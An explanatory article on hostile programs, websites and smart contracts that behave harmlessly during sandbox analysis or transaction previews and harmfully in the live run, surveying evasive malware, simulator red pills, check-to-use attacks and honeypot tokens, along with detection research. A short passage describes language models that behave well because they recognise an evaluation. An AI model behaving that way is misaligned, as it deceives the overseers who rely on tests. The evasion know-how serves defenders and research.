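# Adversarial environments that behave differently when an agent is only rehearsing

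## What a rehearsal is and how it can mislead

Software agents, and people who use digital wallets or virus scanners, often test or inspect an action before doing it for real. They run a suspicious program in an isolated environment, look over a web page before typing a password into it, or preview a payment before authorising it. Any such trial or inspection is a rehearsal, and the execution that has real effects is the live run. A pre-execution check is a decision, based on a rehearsal, about whether the action may go ahead. Those who rely on rehearsals assume that the live run will go the same way, but the makers of a hostile program, website or tool can deliberately make it go differently.

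Suppose an agent's owner asks it to claim a free token that a project is giving to early users. The project's web page has a "Claim" button that produces a transaction for the owner's wallet. As a precaution, the agent previews the transaction before signing it, and the preview shows a small gain and no loss. The agent must then decide whether to sign, and the preview is most of its evidence.

*Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, an article by Scam Sniffer, a company that makes anti-fraud tools for cryptocurrency users, describes the theft of 143.45 ETH (Ethereum's currency, worth about $460,895 in total) from someone who used a "Claim" function of this kind. The wallet's preview showed the user receiving a tiny fraction of one ETH, and an agent relying on that preview would have seen the same gain. The thieves then altered the contract, and the transaction that the user signed emptied the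 wallet.

### The terms

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan how to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes along the way, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

The token in the example exists on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program stored with its data at a fixed address on such a ledger, and users run it by sending it transactions. Interactions with a contract are irreversible, according to the Ethereum documentation's *Introduction to smart contracts*. A wallet is software that manages a user's private key, the secret that controls an account. Signing a transaction means using that key to prove that the account's holder authorised it. According to *Transactions*, another page of the same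 documentation, the signed transaction then goes out to the network and joins a pool of pending ones. It takes effect only when a validator (a computer that adds new blocks of transactions to the chain) picks it up, so some time always passes between the preview and the result.

Transaction simulation produces the preview. *Web3 Transaction Simulation White Paper* (2025), from the wallet maker Zengo, explains that a transaction sent to a contract calls a remote function, and that it is almost impossible to work out by analysis what an arbitrary function will do but much easier to run it and look at the outcome. The simulator executes the transaction against the current state of the chain, without sending it, and reads the outcome from the events that the contract logs, mostly token transfers and approvals (permissions for someone else to move tokens). *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3*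 (2025) gives a typical message, "You will send 100 USDC and receive 0.05 WETH" (USDC and WETH are tokens). The preview reveals many kinds of tampering, such as when attackers have altered a trading site so that it replaces the recipient's address with their own, or a fair exchange rate with a terrible one.

The case for rehearsing is, if anything, stronger for agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts blockchain transactions with calls to ordinary web services. A mistake in a web call usually produces wrong information, while a mistake in a transaction can lose money permanently, and strangers can watch pending transactions and act on them. Some designers therefore make simulation mandatory before any commitment, as in *ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that transact on blockchains. If the simulation shows an unsafe outcome, the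 agent has to make a new plan. The user sees a plain-language preview before any request for a signature.

Outside blockchains, a rehearsal usually takes place in a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several definitions, most of which describe a controlled environment that keeps an untrusted program from accessing any resource it has no permission to use. Security analysts also use sandboxes to judge a program by watching what it does inside.

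Agents also take on new abilities from outside, and somebody has to inspect those too. The Agent Skills documentation describes a skill as a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. At start-up the agent reads only the skill's name and description. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call, commonly over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP documentation lists file access, database queries and team messaging as common examples. Vetting a skill or server before it is installed, whether by a user or a marketplace, is a rehearsal in the same sense as the wallet's preview.

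### When a rehearsal predicts the live run

All these cases share a structure. What an action brings about depends on the action itself, on the state of the world when it happens, and on the conditions of the run, such as the machine it runs on and who is asking. In symbols:

result = F(action, state, conditions)

Here F stands for whatever code responds to the action, such as a contract, a website, a downloaded program or a tool. The rehearsal computes F with the state and conditions of the trial, and the live run computes it again, later and somewhere else. The two results are certain to agree only if everything F reads is the same both times. A sandbox differs from an office laptop in many ways, but a difference affects the prediction only if the program's behaviour depends on it.

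In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware*, Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues define the idea precisely for programs. They call two systems execution-equivalent if every program that starts from the same initial state and receives the same inputs behaves the same way on both. If a program behaves differently on two systems despite having the same initial state and inputs, some instruction must work differently or take a different amount of time on one of them.

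Blockchains look ideal for rehearsals under this rule, but the result of a transaction can depend on when it runs. The Ethereum documentation repeats the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine, where the right inputs guarantee a certain output. A contract also cannot fetch information from outside the chain by itself, which limits what a simulator has to reproduce. Algithami goes further and writes that a transaction produces identical results regardless of when or where it runs. The claim about location is correct, because computers that process the same transaction from the same state reach the same result, which is how they agree on the ledger. But that state can change over time. If someone changes a number in the contract's storage between noon and one o'clock, a transaction that would have paid the user at noon can take the user's money at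 one.

### Three ways to fail

If the action stays fixed, as when an agent signs the exact transaction it previewed, the rehearsal and the live run can differ only because of the conditions, the state, or F itself. A hostile party can influence each of these.

A program or contract can detect a rehearsal from some feature of the run, called a red pill, and do no harm during the trial. An attacker can also let the agent see a clean result, then change the state so that the action does something different. This happens in the check-to-use gap, the time between checking a state and acting on it, known in the literature as TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). Or a server can show the inspector one thing and the real user another, which is called cloaking on the web.

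The "Claim" theft is an example of a change of state, because the thieves rewrote the contract's data after the preview. The theft from BadgerDAO, a financial application on Ethereum, may be an example of a server that selects its victims. According to Zengo's paper, hackers changed the application's web interface to target wealthy users and took $120 million. A visitor with little to steal might well have inspected the site and found nothing wrong.

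The three cases call for different remedies. When code detects a rehearsal, the analyst already has the harmful part, and a more realistic trial or a closer reading of the code may reveal it. A more realistic trial does not help when the state changes after the rehearsal. The preview in the "Claim" theft was correct when the wallet made it, and a flawless simulator would have shown the same tiny gain. When a server sends the harmful version only to selected visitors, the inspector may never receive it, and then no study of what did arrive will find it.

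These categories overlap somewhat. Cloaking is a kind of recognition, because the visitor's identity is one of the conditions of a run, but it happens on the server, where the inspector can't see it. The owner of an upgradeable blockchain contract can replace its whole program, and this still counts as a change of state because the ledger records which code the contract uses.

Researchers have tended to study these problems in separate communities. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that those on check-to-use races and those on threats from MCP tools never cite each other. Yet in both, an agent validates something once and keeps trusting it after it may have changed. Rashidi calls this shared defect "checked once and trusted forever". The phrase also covers installed skills,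 where a single approval can last indefinitely.

### Drift, oversight and deception

A rehearsal can also be wrong without anyone intending it. Zengo gives the example of swapping one token for another on an exchange whose rate keeps moving, where the trader previews one amount and receives a slightly different one. Balzarotti and colleagues found that the same piece of malware can behave differently on two runs even when it contains no checks for an analysis environment. A mismatch between rehearsal and live run is therefore not enough to show deception, which requires that somebody with control over the environment arranged for a harmless result in the trial and a harmful one in the live run. Otherwise, the mismatch is ordinary drift, which a margin of tolerance can usually handle.

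*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) uses "state drift" more broadly, for any difference between the state at the check and the state at execution, including differences that an attacker causes. One attack in that paper, the "sandwich", is hard to classify. A trader spots someone else's pending swap, buys just before it and sells just after it, so that the victim gets a worse price. No part of the environment, including the exchange contract, disguises its behaviour, and the preview was accurate when the wallet made it. The attacker exploits the time between the preview and execution. This is effectively theft, and a guard has to deal with it, but it is closer to a price that moves than to a contract built to pass inspection.

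Malicious content that merely goes unnoticed is different, because it behaves the same way in the rehearsal and the live run. The Ethereum documentation uses the term "blind signing" for users approving raw data that they cannot read, and describes translating the data into a plain summary as the remedy. One version of the token claim in Ghosh's test suite works similarly. A misled agent gives a contract unlimited permission over its tokens, and the claim then takes them. A simulation shows the tokens leaving, but the attack succeeds if the agent does not run one or does not heed the result.

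Previews also have gaps. According to Zengo, mainstream simulators report transfers and approvals but can miss other functions with serious consequences. They also cannot run a message that the user signs now and someone else submits later. A hostile contract may deceive a simulator by logging events that never took place, even if it behaves the same way in the live run. A perfect copy of the chain would not fix this, because the simulator treats the logged events as real.

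Ghosh's results give some idea of how much these distinctions matter. Ghosh scripted 140 harmful scenarios for the laboratory and tested a guard that simulated each transaction and checked the outcome against a spending policy, but enforced nothing afterwards. The guard missed all 50 scenarios in which the attacker acted between the check and the execution, and stopped 81 of the other 90. Because Ghosh designed the scenarios, their proportions don't indicate how often each kind of attack occurs outside the laboratory. The results do show that a competent rehearsal can work well when the harm is already visible but fail completely when the harm comes later.

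In all of these cases, the environment, or whoever controls it, deceives the agent. Researchers also worry about the reverse, where a model gives its evaluators a false picture. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well language models notice when they are under evaluation, describes models that might behave well because they have spotted a test, or badly because they have concluded that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The mechanism is much the same in both cases, since whatever is being tested detects the test conditions and responds to them. When an agent previews a claim transaction, the agent is the tester, and the contract may appear safe only because it is being previewed.

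## Malware that recognises an analysis sandbox

Malware analysts dealt with programs that behave well under observation years before anyone previewed a blockchain transaction. An analyst can study a suspect program by reading its code (static analysis) or by running it (dynamic analysis). Reading the code often fails because malware authors scramble or compress it so that the real instructions appear only in memory, once the program is running. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti point out in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011) that running the program largely avoids this problem.

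The analyst therefore puts the program in a sandbox, lets it run for a few minutes and records which files it creates, which settings it changes and which servers it contacts. Nobody has to be present, which matters to security companies that receive large numbers of new files every day. In *SoK*, a review of 84 papers on malware sandboxes, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues list intrusion detection, forensic analysis and threat intelligence among the services that rely on sandboxes.

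A malware author gains a lot if the program does nothing suspicious in the sandbox, because the report comes back clean and an automated system may let the file through. The same incentive exists wherever people vet code by running it, including agent skills. A sandbox has to run thousands of samples cheaply and record each one closely, so it is hard to avoid some differences from an ordinary laptop that malware can look for.

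### What evasive programs look for

Most sandboxes are virtual machines, simulated computers that run as software on a real one. Virtual machines and the monitoring tools that analysts install in them leave traces that many evasive programs search for. In their survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues call this fingerprinting and consider it the main tactic against sandboxes.

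They also describe a newer "reverse Turing test", in which the program looks for signs that a person is using the computer. A sandbox that is reset for every sample has no owner and nobody using it. LummaC2, a data-stealing program now in circulation, analyses mouse movements for this purpose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion*.

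Some malware evades a sandbox without recognising it. A sandbox can spend only a few minutes on each sample, so a program that stays idle for longer outlasts the analysis. Attackers who target one organisation often have their program confirm that it has reached the right machine before it acts, so it stays inactive in a sandbox as it would on any other wrong machine.

A clean report can also happen by accident. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that steals passwords saved in web browsers. The program first checks whether there is anything to steal and stops if there isn't. An automated analysis service ran it and found nothing malicious, probably because the service's machines had no saved passwords.

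### How common evasion is

The fullest measurement, *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), covers 2016 to 2020. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs under a tool that detects 53 known evasive techniques and, where possible, feeds the program false answers so that it keeps running. Their main sample held 100,000 malicious files, 20,000 from each year. Of the files that started, 32.0% used at least one technique in 2016 and 40.4% in 2020, with a dip to 29.8% in 2018. In a control group of harmless programs, the figure was 8.4%.

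The 40% of malware samples counted as evasive may not all have been able to recognise a sandbox, because the count includes tricks against debuggers (tools for stepping through a program by hand) and against copying a program out of memory, which mainly hinder human analysts. Maffia and colleagues report that about 80% of recent samples used anti-debugging tricks and about 20% looked for a virtual machine. Because only 40% of all samples were evasive, these must be shares of the evasive ones, which would mean that roughly 8% of the malware from 2020 looked for a virtual machine.

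Harmless programs also run many of the same checks. A video editor, for example, may check how many processors a computer has to divide up its work. To see which techniques served evasion, Maffia and colleagues ran 10,000 samples twice, with and without the protective false answers. For the four most common techniques, 92% of samples behaved the same both times, so the researchers left those four out of their counts. For the debugger checks they tested, only 4% behaved the same. The timing of the checks also suggests that they guard the harmful part of the program. In 73% of the malware, about 10% of the actions with effects outside the program came before the first evasive technique, and 77% came after the last.

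A second long-run study, *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (2022), found a gentler trend. Galloro, Polino and colleagues checked 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 for 92 evasive techniques. They describe the 12% rise in evasive samples over the decade as slight, but found that the techniques changed a great deal.

The most recent figures come from a security vendor, Picus, which examined more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. It sorted their actions by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. "Virtualization and Sandbox Evasion" was the fourth most common, as eSecurity Planet reports in *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption*. The website Fixed Intel puts its share at 20% and adds that it had been missing from the top ranks for two years. (The site also says that Picus analysed 221,054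 samples. That is a fifth of 1.1 million, so it is more likely the number that used the technique.)

This 20% is about half the 2020 figure, but it doesn't show that evasion has halved, because the category leaves out the anti-debugging tricks that dominated the earlier count. It is well above the roughly 8% for virtual-machine checks, but it also includes programs that look for a human user, and Picus chose its samples differently. The safest conclusion is that sandbox evasion was common in 2025 and that nobody has measured it consistently for long enough to establish a trend.

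### Comparing several runs

If a program behaves well in one environment and badly in another, the difference is a clue. Balzarotti and colleagues used this idea in 2010 by recording a program's exchanges with the operating system on a reference machine and replaying the system's answers in an analysis environment. Any remaining difference in behaviour suggested that the program was checking its surroundings.

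Lindorfer and colleagues dropped the replay. Their tool, Disarm, runs each sample several times in each of four sandboxes and treats each run as a set of actions, such as creating a particular file. For two runs with action sets A and B,

distance(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the fraction is the number of actions that the runs share divided by the number that occur in either. Identical runs have distance 0, and runs with nothing in common have distance 1. Disarm looks for large distances between sandboxes, and the repeated runs within each sandbox show how much the sample varies anyway. Nobody has to know in advance how a program detects the sandbox, and Disarm led its makers to evasion techniques that were previously unknown.

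Disarm's weak point is its choice of environments. All four were emulators, which imitate a computer's hardware in software. A program that recognises all of them does nothing in any of them, so the distance between its runs is close to 0.

Ordinary variation causes the opposite error. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, studied 7.6 million program runs that an antivirus company recorded in 2018 on 5.4 million real users' computers. They counted the actions in each run and compared the same program across machines. For half of the malware samples, the busiest quarter of runs contained at least 59 more actions than the quietest quarter. For harmless programs, the figure was 8.

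Some of this variation comes from ordinary differences between machines. One worm, Ramnit, tried to gain extra privileges only on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, and only if it didn't already have them, so its behaviour varied quite a lot between machines. Two sandboxes with different versions of Windows would record different behaviour from Ramnit even though it was not avoiding either of them. Avllazagaj and colleagues did not run the samples in sandboxes, so their figures cannot be used to separate evasion from other causes. They did find that file names from a single machine were a poor guide to what the same malware did elsewhere, while names from three machines covered 90% of runs on average.

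### Analysis on real hardware

Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel wanted the comparison to include at least one environment that malware would treat as an ordinary computer. Their system, *BareCloud* (2014), runs samples on physical machines ("bare metal") with no monitoring software. It records network traffic from outside the machine and compares the disk after each run with a clean copy, then restores the disk for the next sample. It misses activity that stays in memory, but Kirat and colleagues argue that malware can do little serious harm without changing the disk or contacting a server.

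The same sample also runs in three conventional analysis systems, each built on a different technology. BareCloud measures how far the behaviour in each one departs from the behaviour on the physical machine. It compares broad types of activity first and details such as file names later, so that a randomly chosen name counts for less. If the three distances are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the overall score is

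D = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 3)

Kirat and colleagues tested the score on 111 samples they had confirmed by hand as evasive and 119 they had found not to be. With a threshold of 0.84, there were no false alarms, but the system caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. The threshold was so high that a program that completely fooled two of the three systems and behaved normally in the third would score 0.82 and go undetected. They also tried a simpler comparison of action sets, similar to Disarm's but without the repeated runs. Even at its best threshold, more than 11% of its alarms were false.

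The researchers then applied the 0.84 threshold to 110,005 samples from a four-month period that began in July 2013, and it flagged 5,835 (5.3%). The true number was probably higher, because the threshold had missed many evasive samples in the test. The 5.3% also can't be generalised to all malware, because the researchers had picked samples by their level of activity in one of the sandboxes. Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical machine but none in any of the three conventional systems, so comparing only those three would have given almost no evidence of evasion.

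Using real hardware does not stop malware from evading analysis by delaying its activity, since a program can wait just as long on a physical machine. A physical machine with nobody at it also looks unused. Kirat and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that attackers may learn to recognise a particular installation by sending it decoy samples that report back.

### Signs of use

The obvious defence against malware that looks for signs of a user is to make the sandbox look used. Kirat and colleagues gave their machines saved logins, a browser history and documents. Alrawi and colleagues recommend similar "wear and tear" among seven guidelines, which they tested on 1,471 malware samples from eight families. A sandbox that followed the guidelines recorded 1.6 to 11.3 times as much activity as one that did not, and its records made it about 25% easier to assign samples to the right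 family.

That comparison tests all the guidelines together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the documents and browser history. Even in the better sandbox, some samples still failed to run, lacked components they needed or resisted analysis. Alrawi and colleagues conclude that there is no "silver bullet" that works for every purpose. Filling a sandbox with realistic data is also of limited use against targeted malware, because the analyst usually doesn't know which victim to imitate.

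To counter malware that waits before acting, sandbox operators have tried making time appear to pass faster, so that a long wait ends within the analysis period. According to the security company McAfee, several malware families then began to check whether something was speeding up their execution. The speed-up had become a red pill, a difference from an ordinary computer that malware could use to recognise the sandbox.

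### Forcing the untaken branch

The defences so far all try to create conditions under which a program will misbehave. Forced execution makes the program follow a particular path whatever the conditions. A check of the surroundings normally ends in a branch, a point where the program goes one way or another depending on some value. X-Force, built by Peng and colleagues, first runs a program normally with random inputs. It then reruns the program many times, forcing a few of the branches to go the other way regardless of what the program has computed.

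A program forced down a path it hasn't prepared for will usually crash, most often because it tries to use memory it never set up. X-Force catches these errors, supplies the missing memory and lets the run continue. The analyst doesn't need to know what a check tests for, or even which branch depends on it.

Peng and colleagues tried this on 10 real malware samples. In one that another team had already analysed, X-Force found several harmful functions missing from the earlier report, including one that deleted every file on the disk. These functions responded to commands from the attackers' server, which had since gone offline, so no ordinary run could have triggered them. The search took 800 runs and about five hours. For the password thief that had received a clean report, 30 runs were enough to reveal the theft.

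X-Force ran 473 times slower than the monitoring tool it was built on. It can't try every combination of branches, so it may miss harmful behaviour. It can also follow a path that no real run would take, and so report harm that could never happen. It did badly on a Perl interpreter, one of the ordinary programs in the tests, because much of what the interpreter does depends on a long history of earlier steps that flipping a few branches does not recreate. It also can't reveal code that a program has yet to download, whichever branches it forces.

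More recently, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, used small language models to steer samples past their evasive checks. Of 334 samples that other tools had marked as evasive, 264 (79%) then showed behaviour that had been absent from normal sandbox runs. That total combines results from 16 combinations of model and prompt, with up to three attempts each, and the best single combination succeeded on only 27.5% of the samples. A sample counted as a success if it showed at least one new behaviour, so some of the 264 may have had other behaviours that stayed hidden.

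### The dispute over transparent sandboxes

Researchers disagree about whether a sandbox should aim to be transparent, meaning that a program inside it cannot tell it from an ordinary computer. Afianian and colleagues think it should not, because new kinds of fingerprinting keep defeating supposedly transparent systems, and malware can evade them without any fingerprinting by waiting. They prefer exploring the paths a program could take, as forced execution does. That approach also has limits, since no method can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm. Kirat and colleagues consider real hardware the most effective way to achieve transparency, but concede that a determined attacker may detect any system that lets malware reach the internet.

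The evidence favours those who doubt that a virtual machine can be hidden from malware. Ether, one of the three conventional systems in the BareCloud experiment, was designed to be transparent, meaning hard for malware to detect, yet 4,562 of the 5,835 samples that BareCloud flagged made no lasting changes under it. Monitoring takes time, and earlier work cited by Kirat and colleagues concluded that very detailed monitoring cannot be hidden from a program that can check an outside clock.

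The defender is also at a disadvantage, having to remove every difference that a program might test for when the malware author needs only one. Publishing a trick makes it easier for analysts to counter and, as Maffia and colleagues note, easier for less skilled malware authors to copy. Lindorfer and colleagues called the result a "never-ending arms race". Repairs are still useful because many malware authors reuse old tricks. When Sui and colleagues tested four major sandboxes against a public collection of 228 checks, 17 checks got past at least one sandbox and the other 211 failed against all four.

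Malware that stays inactive on every virtual machine also misses real targets that use one. Maffia and colleagues found that virtual-machine checks became less common between 2016 and 2020. The most popular of these checks in 2016 and 2017 had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020. They suggest that avoiding virtual machines would be "counterproductive" for attackers because so many companies now run their servers on them, and they conclude that these checks are hardly worth countering any more.

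The decline has been measured, but the explanation for it is a guess, and the Picus ranking for 2025 is a reason not to rely on it. The explanation also gives malware authors a reason only to stop avoiding virtual machines in general. They can still check for analysis tools or a missing user and lose hardly any victims, because few of the computers they want to infect are full of such tools or have no user.

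*Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) explores a defence that plants the signs of an analysis system on ordinary computers, so that evasive malware withholds its malicious behaviour there too. This is meant to slow the spread of an infection, and users would still need malware detection. If enough people adopted the defence, malware authors would have to either give up those victims or remove the check for an analysis system, and without the check their programs would also behave maliciously in the sandbox.

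## Smart contracts that recognise a simulated transaction

Wallet makers took the idea of transaction simulation from malware analysis. A contract that can detect a simulation can deceive the wallet, just as evasive malware deceives an analyst. In 2023 the wallet maker Zengo found that almost every simulator it inspected was easy to detect.

### How a wallet builds a preview

*Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) describes how a transaction passes through a wallet extension, a wallet that runs inside a web browser. A website proposes the transaction, and the extension first checks the raw request for signs of fraud. If it finds any, or has no simulator, it shows the user the request with any warnings. Otherwise, the simulator works out what the transaction would change, and the extension checks those changes for fraud before displaying them. Once the user signs, the wallet immediately sends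 the transaction to the network.

The simulator can copy most of the conditions of a real transaction. According to Zengo, it decodes which function the transaction calls and with what inputs, then runs the contract's actual on-chain code. It also uses the chain's current state, including the user's real balance.

The rest of the information doesn't exist yet when a transaction is previewed. A contract can read details of the block that contains its transaction, such as when the block was made and who produced it, as well as the fee the sender is paying. A previewed transaction isn't in any block, and the user may not have settled on a fee. The simulator therefore copies the action and the state in F(action, state, conditions) but has to make up some of the conditions.

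Many values would be valid, so developers are tempted to fill each gap with a constant such as zero. This makes little difference to most benign contracts. But if the constant never occurs in a real block, any contract that reads it can detect the simulation. Such a constant is called a red pill, after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is simulated.

After the run, the wallet briefly summarises the events the contract logged, but the summary doesn't show which values the simulator made up. In *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, a conference talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, Persson (2024) listed known risks including changes of state, randomness, and contracts that behave differently on the chain than in simulation.

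### Zengo's disclosure

Zengo examined other vendors' products while preparing to add simulation to its own wallet. Cointelegraph (2023) reported the results on 21 March. According to Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions*, the researchers looked at how malware authors had responded to sandboxes and tried the same approach on wallets. They searched Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum contracts, for instructions that might return a different result in a simulation. The best candidates were the variables that describe the current block and the fee.

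Zengo's demonstration used the address of the block's producer, which Solidity calls "coinbase". The name is unrelated to the company Coinbase, although the demonstration used that company's wallet. When the wallet simulated a transaction on Polygon, a blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum, it filled in an address of all zeros. Zengo's contract took a payment from the user. If the producer's address was all zeros, the contract sent back something valuable. Otherwise, it just kept the payment.

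The wallet's preview showed that the user would send 0.1 MATIC (Polygon's currency), worth about ten cents, and receive 0.016 WETH, worth about $30. When the user sent the transaction, they received nothing. Researchers did this as a demonstration, and Zengo did not report any thefts that used the method.

The finding that "almost every" simulator was vulnerable comes without a count, and Zengo's later white paper says only that the researchers tested "a few". It is good evidence that competent developers easily made this mistake, but it can't show what share of all wallets were affected. (Zengo also makes a competing wallet, though several vendors confirmed the problem by paying it rewards.)

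Most vendors fixed their simulators quickly, and Zengo describes the fix as fairly simple. The simulator replaces the constants with realistic values, such as the fee the user chose and the address of the latest real block's producer. That address could turn out to be correct, because the same producer sometimes makes two blocks in a row. One extension, which Zengo did not name, still had the flaw when the disclosure came out.

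The white paper followed in February 2025, with support from the Ethereum Foundation. It repeats the demonstration, describes the other limits of simulation and provides a test contract that wallet developers can run against their own simulators. Zengo advises developers to use an established simulator where possible, because "Transaction Simulation is not easy to get right", and to combine its results with other evidence, such as the reputation of the address involved.

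### When a wrong preview is worse than none

Zengo argued that users in its demonstration would have been "better off without this wrong simulation". A newly created malicious contract has no control over anyone's money, so its maker has to persuade people to send some. Users can see without a simulator that they are sending 0.1 MATIC, but they don't know whether they will get anything in return. The false preview indicates that they will, and they have reason to trust it because it appears in their own wallet.

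The argument applies to contracts that an attacker wrote. Zengo considers it a greater danger when a hostile or hacked website asks the user to sign a harmful transaction with a legitimate contract, such as a well-known token. The attacker can't add a red pill to that contract, so a simulation will usually reveal the harm. In its white paper, Zengo therefore calls simulation a "mandatory" tool for modern wallets. It also warns that a poorly tested simulator creates a false sense of security.

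Which effect is larger depends on what people would do without the preview. A false preview harms someone who would otherwise have refused to send money to an unknown contract, but someone who would have signed anyway loses nothing extra. Zengo did not test how users behave in either case. An agent instructed to sign whenever the preview shows a profit resembles the first person, because the false preview causes it to sign.

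### WalletProbe's test of 39 wallets

About two years after Zengo's disclosure, Hu and colleagues built WalletProbe, a program that tests wallet extensions automatically. Most wallet makers don't publish their code, so WalletProbe clicks through the menus, submits transactions and reads the display with text-recognition software. It takes pending Ethereum transactions and examples from scam reports, then alters them to produce more test cases. To test a simulator, it compares the result the wallet displayed with what the transaction did on the chain.

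Hu and colleagues tested 39 popular extensions, of which 34 were wallets and five were tools that only check transactions for danger. Ten of the 39 offered simulation, and all ten could give a misleading preview if another transaction changed the chain's state first. Only two, MetaMask and Rabby, also had the weakness that Zengo had described. For example, both set the fee variable to zero when they previewed a transaction on Ethereum. The researchers found seven such values that a contract could exploit in the two wallets.

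The other eight extensions avoided the problem by showing no simulated result when a transaction depended on one of these values. The eight included Coinbase's wallet, the one in Zengo's demonstration. The results suggest that public disclosure led to repairs in the products Zengo had examined, but not in every wallet, even among the best known.

The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used the trick in practice. They searched contracts deployed on the chain between January and November 2024 and found 26 whose code chooses between two courses of action based on one of these values, with a payment or a call to another contract depending on the choice.

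The 26 contracts are best treated as suspected cases, because this pattern does not prove intent. A contract could depend on the fee for a legitimate reason. For example, a token sale might reject unusually high fees so that bots can't push ahead of other buyers. Hu and colleagues found the contracts by reading code and did not report simulating them to see whether the preview differed from the real result.

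The paper's estimate of the losses is ambiguous. Hu and colleagues give an average of 107.58 transactions per contract and, in the same sentence, a loss of $60,000. As the sentence is written, the loss is also an average per contract, which would make the total for all 26 contracts about $1.56 million, or $558 per transaction. If $60,000 is the total, the loss is about $21 per transaction.

In another fraud in the same paper, contracts with reassuring function names took payments and gave nothing back, costing victims about $430 per transaction. That is closer to the first reading, but losses vary too much between frauds for the comparison to show which reading is right. Hu and colleagues also don't explain how they decided that the money was lost, so neither figure is a proven cost of contracts that recognise simulation.

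MetaMask and Rabby accepted the researchers' advice and began hiding previews for transactions that depend on such values. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is less convenient for users. Someone dealing with an honest contract that happens to read the fee now has to decide without a preview.

Contracts with reassuring function names, such as "ClaimRewards", are a danger in wallets that have no simulator and display only the function's name. An accurate preview would show the user money going out and nothing coming in. The researchers counted 7,049 such contracts and more than $15.5 million in losses, about ten times the higher estimate for the 26 suspects.

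Hiding the preview and filling in realistic values reflect different views of the problem. Zengo saw a programming shortcut that developers could fix, while Hu and colleagues consider it an inherent limit of simulation. Both are partly right. A wallet can use the fee its user has chosen, but it can't predict with certainty who will produce the next block. A realistic guess removes the obvious sign of a simulation but doesn't guarantee that the preview is right. A missing preview is at least unambiguous for an agent, whose designers can make it stop whenever there is none.

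### Tokens that cannot be sold

Trap tokens are a far more common way to cheat a buyer who relies on a quick test. The usual kind, called a honeypot token, lets people buy but not sell. Token contracts on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20, which fixes the functions a token must offer but not the code inside them, so a token's creator can write a transfer function that works only for a chosen list of accounts.

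The largest recent study, *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026), followed 83 Telegram channels whose organisers told subscribers to buy a particular token all at once to drive up its price. Almost all of the 3,677 events took place on BNB Smart Chain, which works much like Ethereum. In 71.5% of them, the token was a trap for the subscribers themselves. Victims of these frauds lost more than $7.2 million in total.

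To identify the traps, the researchers built a tool called HoneyCheck that simulates a purchase and then a sale. These tokens trade through pools, which are contracts that hold a supply of the token and a supply of ordinary currency. If a pool holds x of the currency and y of the token, it sets its price so that the product xy stays the same after each trade. Leaving aside the exchange's own fee, a buyer who pays in an amount a should receive

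b = y · a / (x + a)

If a pool holds 100 units of currency and 1,000,000 tokens, a payment of 0.1 units should buy about 999 tokens. If only 50 arrive, the token's contract has taken 95% of the purchase.

HoneyCheck copies the chain as it stood just after the organiser's announcement, gives a new account some currency and buys a small amount of the token. It then authorises the exchange to take the tokens and tries to sell them. Cernera and colleagues counted a token as a trap if the authorisation or sale failed, or if either trade lost more than 90% of the expected amount. Of 2,121 tokens, 1,492 were traps by this definition.

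Most of the 1,492 traps did nothing to fool a simulation. The sale failed immediately for 983 of them, the authorisation failed for 112, and 206 took nearly everything as a fee. A buyer who simulated both the purchase and the sale would have seen the problem. Simulating only the purchase would have missed most of these traps, even on a perfect copy of the chain, because the purchase usually went through.

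The remaining 191 tokens, about 13% of the traps, allowed a sale immediately after purchase but blocked later ones. The researchers call this an "anti-simulation" mechanism because a simple test buys and sells at once, whereas a person usually waits. HoneyCheck detected these tokens by pausing between the two trades. It found 62 of them with a one-second pause and all 191 with a ten-second pause. Longer pauses, up to ten minutes, revealed no more.

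In the contracts that the researchers could read, the code measures the time since the buyer's purchase, so even these tokens do not recognise a simulation in the strict sense. A real person who sold quickly enough would also get the money back, and a simulated buyer who waits is blocked. The contract relies on testers selling soon after they buy, much as some malware stays idle until the sandbox analysis ends.

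The simulator has an advantage over the sandbox here. When sandbox operators speed up time, a program can detect this by checking an outside clock. A contract can't read data from outside the chain by itself, so the simulator controls the only clock the contract can read and can simulate a wait using almost no resources.

HoneyCheck flagged 90.2% of 1,859 tokens from an existing collection of traps and none of 967 tokens from a list that an exchange had reviewed. But it can't detect a trap whose owner blocks each buyer by hand after the purchase, because the block doesn't exist yet when the test runs.

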